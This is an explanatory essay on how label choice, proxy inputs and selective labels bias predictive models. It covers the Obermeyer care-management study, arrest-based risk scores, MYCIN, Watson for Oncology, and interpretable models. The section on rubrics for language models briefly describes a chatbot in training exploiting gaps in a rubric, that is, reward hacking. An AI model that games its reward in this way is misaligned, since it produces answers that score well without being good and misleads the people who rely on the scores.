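But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample was insured, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and lower trust in doctors. Even an accurate forecast of spending will therefore typically rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

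Comparing average spending would not have helped either. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they had more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

### What a different label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who automatically qualify for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues got this figure from a simulation, not a new model. At the 97th-percentile threshold, they swapped the White patient just above the line with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the gap, but a hospital could hardly adopt the procedure as a policy, since it requires sorting patients by race and knowing how ill each will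 turn out to be.

To learn what a usable model could achieve, the researchers trained three new ones that differed only in the label. For each model, they calculated what share of the whole sample's spending and illness came from the 3% of patients rated most at risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
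|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others, and a developer could have defended any of them on the usual performance measures. The racial make-up of the group varied far more than performance did. Switching the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

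Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

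The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, however. It comes from medical records, which may omit illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses, the count understated the bias it was used to reveal. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health, so developers can hope to find a better label, though perhaps not a fully correct one.

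### When an extra input makes a prediction worse

When no better label is available, developers can still choose the inputs more carefully. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, it can be a mistake to follow the usual advice to give a model all available data because training will ignore whatever doesn't help.

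Let *Y* be the true outcome and *Y*′ the recorded label. One model predicts *Y*′ from a set of inputs *X*, and a fuller model predicts it from *X* and an extra input *Z*. Both predict *Y*′ as well as their inputs allow. Let *D* be the fuller model's prediction minus the simpler one's, which is the adjustment that *Z* makes for a given person. The theorem is equivalent to this equation:

change in mean squared error for *Y* = E[*D*²] − 2E[Cov(*D*, *Y* | *X*)].

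Here E is an average over people. The covariance compares people with the same *X*, and is positive if *Z* tends to raise the predictions of those whose true outcome is higher. Since E[*D*²] is never negative, *Z* reduces the error only if its adjustments move predictions towards the true outcome enough to outweigh E[*D*²]. When the label is the true outcome, or differs from it only by independent random noise, the last term is exactly twice E[*D*²], so adding *Z* cannot increase the error. With a biased label, the adjustments may be unrelated to the true outcome or move predictions away from it, and then the error rises.

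Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for predictions that are linear in *Z*. Developers should leave *Z* out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

Their main example is crime. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial wants to know whether that person will commit another crime, but developers can train a risk score only on arrests and convictions. Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

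Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 residents each, and in each, the same 50 people commit crimes every year. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, the police arrest 60% of offenders and 20% of everyone else each year. In the lightly policed one, they arrest 20% of offenders and 2% of everyone else. After a year, 40 people in the heavily policed neighbourhood have an arrest record, and 30 of them are offenders. In the lightly policed one, 11 people have a record, and 10 are offenders. An arrest is therefore weaker evidence of crime where policing is heavy, since 75% of the people arrested there are offenders, compared with 91% where policing is light.

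The following year, the police will arrest half of those 40 people again, but only about 18% of the 11. A model that uses the neighbourhood will predict these arrest rates correctly, giving the two groups scores of 50% and 18%. It will therefore rank them in the wrong order for crime. A model that doesn't use the neighbourhood would give all 51 people a score of 43%. As a forecast of crime, that score has a mean squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the model that uses the neighbourhood.

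The result can reverse if neighbourhood has a strong effect on crime itself. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues varied that effect in a simulation, and the model without neighbourhood predicted behaviour better only when the effect was small.

One of their two case studies used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. A simple model predicted future arrests from a person's age and number of past arrests, and a fuller one also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it, using a number, ρ, for the link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. By their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the latest arrest was in an ordinary district. In a heavily policed district, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

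The simple model was better at ranking people by future crime whenever ρ was negative, and the fuller model was better when ρ was positive enough. Since ρ cannot be determined from the arrest data, the case study does not settle whether risk scores should use location. But a developer who includes location is, knowingly or not, making an assumption about policing.

The other case study returned to care management, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. It compared two models that predicted cost, which was still the wrong label. One used 150 inputs, and the simpler one used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographic details and past spending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then checked which patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The simpler model found more of these patients and enrolled more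 Black patients, however many places the programme had.

Changing the label is the more direct remedy. If the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small group. That may be too little data to train a model, but developers can use it to decide which inputs to keep.

### Inputs that stand in for race or wealth

The care-management software never received patients' race, which shows that leaving race out can achieve little. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain that other data may also carry racial bias. A person's number of past offences, for example, can reflect bias in policing and plea bargaining. Developers who leave out only race keep that bias, but if they remove every input it affects, they may have little left to predict from.

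A model's inputs can also be proxies for access to health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, although none of them is relevant to strokes. They identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

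Language models can respond to cues of this kind in a written description. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested this in emergency triage, where American nurses usually rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate 220 emergency records. Zhang then added a sentence about something that was not supposed to affect urgency, such as insurance, housing or transport, in a favourable or an unfavourable version. The two versions produced significantly different ratings for three quarters of the 32 topics. For some topics, both versions moved the rating in the same direction.

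The model rated patients as more urgent if they had come by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to have come by ambulance than Black patients whom nurses had rated as equally urgent. Zhang inferred from these findings that the model would tend to move White patients up the queue, but did not measure this effect.

Another weakness is that the evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one older model on few records. Some of the added sentences are also relevant to urgency. A good nurse would want to know, for example, that the patient had left hospital within the past two weeks, and arrival by ambulance may be a real sign of severe illness. The same input can both help to identify sick patients and put one racial group at a disadvantage, so removing it may make the ratings fairer but less accurate.

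### Outcomes recorded only for some people

In many settings, an outcome is recorded only if someone first makes a particular decision, a problem known as *selective labels*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives bail and credit as examples. A court learns whether a defendant offends while awaiting trial only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. Developers therefore train and test their models only on people with recorded outcomes. If the jailed defendants would not have offended, a model that rates them as dangerous is wrong about every one, but its accuracy figures will not include those errors.

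Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that selective labels can even reverse a model's ranking. They studied the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks show clearly on an ECG, but it can look normal in unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart. To confirm the diagnosis, doctors pass a catheter into the heart's arteries, but they do this only for patients they are already worried about.

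Suppose that 1,000 people have a normal ECG, and 50 of them have a disease that the ECG cannot show. Doctors test 40 of the 50 because of their symptoms, along with 48 of the 950 healthy people, so 45% of the tested patients with a normal ECG are ill. Suppose also that doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG, and 30% of those patients are ill. A model trained only on tested patients will predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one, although the true risks are 5% and 30%.

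Something similar happened with real patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict whether doctors would insert a stent or perform bypass surgery after the catheter test, using data from patients tested at an American hospital. Among tested patients, the models' AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, the researchers checked the scores against serious cardiac events within 30 days. The AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, which means that patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

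The two AUC ranges refer to different outcomes, because untested patients have no catheter result, but this cannot fully explain the gap between them. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on a Chinese dataset and applied them to the same untested patients, using the same 30-day outcome. Models trained on heart attacks that tend to show on an ECG had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, but one trained on unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31. Serious cardiac events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients the angina model rated safest, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

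Unstable angina is a real diagnosis that doctors care about, so it would pass most tests of a label's validity. It was still a harmful target for a model given only ECGs and trained only on patients whom doctors had tested. Schubert and colleagues advise developers to choose a target that can be detected from the model's inputs, and to evaluate the model on people whom doctors did not test.

### How developers choose labels in practice

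In textbook measurement, a researcher defines a construct, designs a way to measure it and then collects the data. Commercial developers usually have to start from data that somebody else collected for another purpose. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent eighteen months observing a corporate data science team, which repeatedly changed its prediction task as it learned what data it could get and which outcomes it could predict.

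Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found much the same when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. *Bricolage* is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever materials are at hand. The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, usable in other settings and affordable. If a candidate failed to meet one of these criteria, they might replace it or combine several outcomes into one. Some gave up the project when they couldn't find a suitable target.

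The cost of care would likely be chosen this way because insurers already record it and models predict it well. Swapping labels to make prediction easier is risky because the outcome that matters may be the harder one to predict. Improvised labels can also be good, however. The index that reduced the bias in the care-management software was one such combination of outcomes.

Fifteen interviews can show how developers make these choices but not how often they choose badly. Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two software systems built to help teams choose a target, since most tools are used after that choice has been made. Researchers have also developed statistical tests for comparing candidate labels, but these help only if somebody has recorded a better label.

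### Better labels or fewer predictions

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias and keep the benefits of prediction. Although Barocas is interested in how teams choose their targets, he and his co-authors Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object more broadly in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2022) to all systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide how to treat them on that basis. One example is COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

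"Against Predictive Optimization" examines systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or experience, and to make decisions about them based on those predictions. The paper draws on a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages, which found 47 such systems in use, and examines the eight most consequential against seven objections from earlier research. The 2022 version called this kind of decision-making "presumptively illegitimate". The version published in 2024 argues instead that it fails on its own terms. The later claim is easier to test, because it holds these systems to the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise.

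A better label would address only one of the seven objections, the mismatch between the label and the construct. Another objection is that a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A court that set higher bail for people with high risk scores might therefore contribute to the crimes it was trying to prevent, even if the scores were accurate.

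The same objection applies to the care-management programme. Hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and the software relies on the assumption that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but changing the label the software predicts does not test it.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can observe the true outcome, at least for a sample of people. In health care, Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with blood tests and later diagnoses. No such record exists for undetected crime, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate it. The reformers' advice is therefore hardest to follow in the criminal courts, where a wrong prediction can deprive someone of their liberty.

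Defenders of prediction reply that human judgement relies on proxies too. If a hospital abandons its software, someone still has to allocate a limited number of places, and doctors cannot observe future need any more than a model can. A judge who reads an arrest record uses the same proxy as a risk score, usually without stating how much weight they give it.

People also make serious errors with these proxies. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which nurses gave about a third of the most urgent patients the wrong rating. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive a rating that was too low.

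In the care-management study, doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors knew which patients the software had flagged, so the study did not test their unaided judgement. They also had information from the medical records, but they corrected little of the software's error.

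Human error does not make a faulty label valid. A hospital's doctors may also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a popular product repeats the same mistake in every hospital that buys it. But the manufacturer could remove most of the measured bias by changing one label, and no comparable change would correct thousands of doctors at once. Mullainathan made this argument himself in a 2019 newspaper article, "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People". It is harder to establish whether models or people make better decisions overall, especially in the courts, because a fair comparison would require knowing what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

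## The case for building expert knowledge into the model

Doctors in the care-management study corrected few of the software's errors, but doctors know a great deal that insurance claims leave out. From the mid-1960s, researchers at Stanford University tried to build programs mainly from this kind of expert knowledge. Their first, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and from it they concluded that specialized knowledge mattered more than general methods of reasoning. On this view, a model that lacks such knowledge will make mistakes that any practitioner could have prevented. The main difficulty is getting experts' knowledge into the program intact.

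### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, which the Stanford group began in the early 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It was an *expert system*, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge that people have written down for it. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the results of nearly a decade of work on MYCIN, which eventually had about 500 rules, most of them in if-then form. Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism is round and does not hold a violet laboratory dye, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis.

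The program worked backwards from a goal, a method that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could do so and checked their conditions. If it had not yet determined whether a condition held, doing so became a new goal with its own rules. When it had no more rules to try, it asked the doctor.

Doctors rarely gave the researchers rules that held without exception, so most rules had a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Rule 9 had a factor of 0.8. The program multiplied a rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, it combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.7. It treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown.

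This arithmetic had odd results. Early versions of the program added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold. The researchers later divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives about 0.995 in the same case. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later proved that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. Combining evidence this way also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once we know whether the conclusion is true. Fever and sweating are not independent, so two rules at 0.5, each using one of these symptoms, would reach 0.75 partly by counting the same fact twice.

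It was also unclear what the numbers measured. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that most of them mixed probability with costs and benefits. For example, the experts gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics, not only because it is likely. A low number could also mean that the expert doubted the rule. A hospital with different priorities could not change the priorities without also changing the forecasts. It could have done so if the developers had kept the two separate, as Gans recommends.

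The exact values had little effect on which drugs the program recommended. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the recommended drugs stayed the same in all ten. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 allowed, the drugs changed in three cases, though the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. One antibiotic often works against many bacteria, so a different list could still lead to the same drugs. But the result also suggests that most of the useful knowledge was in the conditions the experts had chosen rather than the numbers they attached to them.

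MYCIN's treatment advice compared well with that of experts. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) asked eight outside specialists to assess treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who had proposed each one. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. The test was small, and the low scores for the faculty show how much experts disagreed about good treatment.

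### What the answer to "why" left out

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see the reason for a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it printed its current goal, to identify the organism's family, and the rule it was using. It also listed the conditions it had already established and the one it still needed. A second WHY displayed the goal above that one. The doctor could also type HOW to see how the program had reached a conclusion, and the explanation sometimes ended with "You said so" and the number of a question the doctor had answered earlier.

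These explanations were faithful, because the program printed the rules it had actually used, but they left out the reasons behind the rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained neither fact. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, for example when a child has a life-threatening infection and there is no other treatment.

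Clancey reports that when he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Other knowledge was lost when it was turned into rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that a chance pattern in one hospital's patients, a known side effect and a plain definition all looked alike in that form. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write in *Expert Systems* that programs of this type often did not specify the limits of their knowledge.

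### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Getting the rules from an expert was slow. A *knowledge engineer*, usually a programmer, interviewed the expert, wrote the rules, reran old cases to check whether the new rules had broken anything, and went back to the expert if they had. The expert then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the process began again. *Knowledge Engineering* identifies this loop as one of the main problems in building an expert system, and Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call it a "well-known and crucial bottleneck."

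The Stanford group had hoped that experts could add rules without reading the existing ones. But experts often needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and sometimes they had to learn how the program would combine it with others. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, for example, had split his knowledge into many small clues with factors of 0.05 or 0.1, which together might pass the 0.2 threshold. In the group's emails from 1976, Clancey objected that some combinations of clues made no medical sense, and that a doctor who saw them together would stop and ask what was going on.

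Jan Aikins, another member of the group, passed on a warning from a Stanford professor of infectious diseases that even if the Stanford experts agreed on the right numbers, experts on the East Coast probably would not. Aikins feared that the more precisely the group defined its numbers, the more disagreement it would invite.

The researchers planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease rules in 1978. So its test results show that hand-written rules can produce expert-level advice, but not that doctors would have used the advice or that patients would have done better.

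### Learning from experts' labels

Most developers now ask experts to label examples instead of writing rules. A radiologist marks a thousand scans as normal or abnormal, and the model learns what the abnormal ones have in common. The radiologist doesn't have to explain her judgments, which helps because experts often can't. But the labels omit her reasons and doubts, and they don't show whether a colleague would have agreed.

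Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 scans, and each calls 20 of them positive:

| | Doctor B: positive | Doctor B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: positive | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor A: negative | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 scans, which sounds respectable. But two people who each called a random 20% positive would agree on 68% of scans by luck, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

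κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on how common positives are. If each doctor had called 50 scans positive and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6.

Suppose the developers train a model on Doctor A's labels and it copies her perfectly. Tested against more of her labels, it is 100% accurate. By Doctor B's labels, it misses half the abnormal scans and half of its alarms are false, so it is 80% accurate, the same as a model that never raises an alarm. The developers can't fix this by moving the threshold, because the doctors flag the same number of scans but disagree about which ones are abnormal.

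The table cannot show which doctor is right. The model misses a third of the patients if all 30 scans that either doctor flagged show disease, and half its alarms are false if only the ten scans that both flagged do. Training on both sets of labels would at least preserve the disagreement, since a model that learned them well would give the disputed scans a score of about 50%. Developers who have a senior doctor settle each dispute get cleaner labels but lose the record of the disagreement. To find out who is right, developers need evidence other than the doctors' opinions, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health.

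### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is the best-known case of a product that depended on very few experts. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented in summer 2017. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and raised serious questions about how IBM had built the product's content. In one example that STAT published, the software suggested bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns against giving it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

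The slides attributed the problems largely to the training. IBM's engineers and the centre's doctors had used a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had invented. According to an account quoted by Best Practice AI, only one or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. Invented cases let experts cover situations that rarely occur in the records. But a doctor who invents a patient includes the details she thinks are relevant, and may leave out the combinations that make real patients hard to treat.

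The product relied on one or two doctors for each cancer, so it also risked copying their individual preferences, like the model that copied Doctor A. Gizmodo Australia suggested at the time that other hospitals may have received the preferences of a few New York specialists as though they were conclusions drawn from the evidence. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that his hospital couldn't use the product for most cases.

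IBM disputed the report, telling Fortune (2018) that it was neither accurate nor timely and that 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products. Memorial Sloan Kettering told Advisory Board (2018) that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and that no actual patient had received them. STAT also found no sign that anyone had died because of the advice. The public evidence is a news report about company slides. It establishes that IBM's own reviewers found dangerous errors, but not how often the released product made them.

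### Choosing inputs and setting constraints

Experts can also help by choosing the model's inputs. MYCIN had a rule for meningitis patients on steroids, the drugs that the hospital's developers left out in the opening example. A nurse who reviewed the hospital model's list of inputs would probably have asked for steroids to be included. Her review would take an afternoon instead of years of interviews, but it would add only the name of a column. Training would still have to recover from the records what she already knows about how steroids affect a temperature reading. Experts may also leave out an input because they don't know that it matters.

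A *constraint* can convey more. The most common kind fixes the direction of a relationship, such as requiring that the predicted risk must not fall as a given symptom gets worse if everything else stays the same. During training, the software rejects any version of the model that breaks this condition.

Suppose the hospital's records include 400 patients who were moderately breathless at discharge, of whom 64 came back, and 100 who were severely breathless, of whom 11 came back. The rates are 16% and 11%, so an unconstrained model would rate the sicker patients as safer. But the hospital had sent the severely breathless patients home with oxygen and a daily visit from a nurse. (A well-known pneumonia model made a similar mistake about patients with asthma.) A model that obeys the constraint cannot reproduce the drop, so its best fit gives both groups the same risk, 75 in 500, or 15%.

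The constraint improves the estimate but doesn't fully correct it. If 30% of the severely breathless patients would have come back without the extra care, the new estimate is still only half what it should be, because the constraint set only the direction of the effect and the model still took its size from the misleading records. The constraint also hides a useful warning, since a risk that falls as a symptom worsens would lead a doctor to ask how the hospital had treated those patients. Developers would do well to look at the unconstrained model first.

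A constraint can also be wrong. Body temperature is dangerous at both extremes, so requiring predicted risk to rise with temperature would understate the danger to a patient who is unusually cold. And if the experts share a mistaken belief, a constraint based on it stops the data from correcting it.

### Feedback and rubrics for language models

For a chatbot, experts usually judge finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually pool people's choices between answers as if everyone were equally good at judging. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested what this costs. They assumed that a person chooses the better of two options with probability

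1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much better it really is and *β* is the person's expertise on that question. If *d* is 2, someone with a *β* of 1 chooses correctly 88% of the time, and someone with a *β* of 0.1 only 55% of the time, little better than tossing a coin.

Two simple simulated robots learned from feedback given by four simulated teachers, each an expert in a different area. The walking robot's final reward averaged 259 when a randomly chosen teacher answered each question and 890 when the most expert teacher answered. For a robot balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756, but these results varied so much across the five runs that they are weak evidence.

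The choice of questions also mattered. Some comparisons fell between the teachers' areas of expertise, so no teacher could judge them well. Asking only about pairs of similar behaviours avoided this problem and raised the walking robot's reward to 950. But it lowered the other robot's reward to 580, perhaps because the behaviours in many pairs were too alike for the comparison to be informative.

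The experiment shows how much asking the right person can help, but not how to find that person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the program each teacher's true expertise, which nobody knows for real people. A developer could estimate it from how consistently a person answers similar questions, though a specialist with a firm but mistaken opinion would also answer consistently.

Developers can instead ask experts to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. A separate language model checks an answer against the list, and the total score can serve as the reward in training. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation.

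This resembles MYCIN in some ways. Experts are again writing down what they know in pieces that other people can read and dispute, and a point value, like a certainty factor, can hide several judgements in one number. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, and two each for asking about medicines, explaining possible causes and recommending a follow-up visit. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance gets six points, and one that only tells the patient to call an ambulance gets five, though any doctor would rank the second answer higher. The experts could make the ambulance advice compulsory, but only if they had thought of the problem, and a chatbot in training will produce many answers they did not think of, so anything the rubric omits is open to reward hacking.

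Ambiguous wording also causes problems. MYCIN sometimes prompted doctors to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and its builders could only hope that the doctors meant the same thing by the word as the expert who wrote the rule. A rubric that rewards "adequate" safety advice has the same problem, because the grading model has to interpret the word.

### When learning from data works better

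The main objection to building in expert knowledge is that programs that learn for themselves have often beaten programs full of human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this has happened repeatedly over seventy years of AI research. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power win in the end. In the clearest example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 only by playing against itself. It then won by 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games.

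MYCIN's history supports part of Sutton's case. If doctors often cannot say why a rule is right, interviews will never capture everything they know. But a model that learns from their decisions or their patients' outcomes may pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. Yu and his colleagues had the most difficulty with weighing many small clues, which statistical training does well if there are enough cases.

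In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the objective is exactly what the designers want, and the program can play millions of games to find out what works. A hospital has neither advantage. More records would have made the care-management software better at predicting cost, which was the wrong target. In the heart study by Schubert and colleagues, researchers needed medical knowledge to identify which diseases an electrocardiogram could reveal. When cases are scarce, a known fact about a drug may also be more useful than the few relevant records.

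The Stanford group saw the appeal of learning from records, although it did not try this for MYCIN. *Knowledge Engineering* suggests that a program could learn from a hospital's patient records and might skip the long early stage in which an expert defines the problem, if the records contain the terms needed to solve it. In the hospital example they did not, because the database had no entry for patients who became dangerously ill at home.

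## The case for models that people can read

Experts who can read a finished model can find and correct its mistakes, so they do not have to put everything they know into it in advance. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, developers should build an interpretable model, which is its own explanation, instead of building an opaque model and attaching a post-hoc explanation. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it.

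Her other reasons concern the people who use the output. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually brutal can adjust a risk score for that only if she knows what the score already includes. Adding an explanation also leaves an organization with two models to check for faults instead of one.

What people can read depends on the field, so Rudin offers no single definition of an interpretable model. Usually, developers have restricted the model's form so that somebody can use it or it obeys constraints from experts. For data in tables, a useful restriction is often *sparsity*, meaning few terms. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

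### Rule lists, point scores and curves

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that a reader goes through in order, stopping at the first that applies. A program called CORELS produced this one from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
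- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest total, which is the share of people the list misclassifies plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 34% of people has a total of 0.37, and a list of ten rules that misclassifies 31% has a total of 0.41, so CORELS chooses the shorter one. Older programs added one condition at a time and could end up with 200 where five would have been as accurate. CORELS can prove that no other list has a lower total, and it did so for the Broward County data in under a minute.

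A *point score* adds or subtracts a few whole points for each fact about a person. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. A program called RiskSLIM produced one that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24, and it subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record has zero points and a predicted risk of 26.9%. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers tends to lose accuracy. RiskSLIM instead searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10, with a penalty for each one that is not zero.

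An *additive model* has a curve for each input and adds up the curves' heights at the input values. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues used one to predict deaths from pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The sum starts at −2.2, and a total of *s* means a risk of death of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If every curve is at zero, the risk is about 10%. The age curve subtracts 0.27 for patients under 50 and adds 0.35 at age 86. If the other curves stay at zero, the risk is 7.8% for a 30-year-old and 13.6% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the sum, which raises the older patient's risk to at least 30%.

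Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Developers can also add terms for pairs of inputs and show each term as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The pneumonia data came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Pneumonia had put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, and the researchers wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained the models on 9,847 patients from 78 hospitals and tested them on another 4,352.

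Caruana, who worked on the project, and his colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's datasets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, because one of the if-then rules that a less accurate program learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

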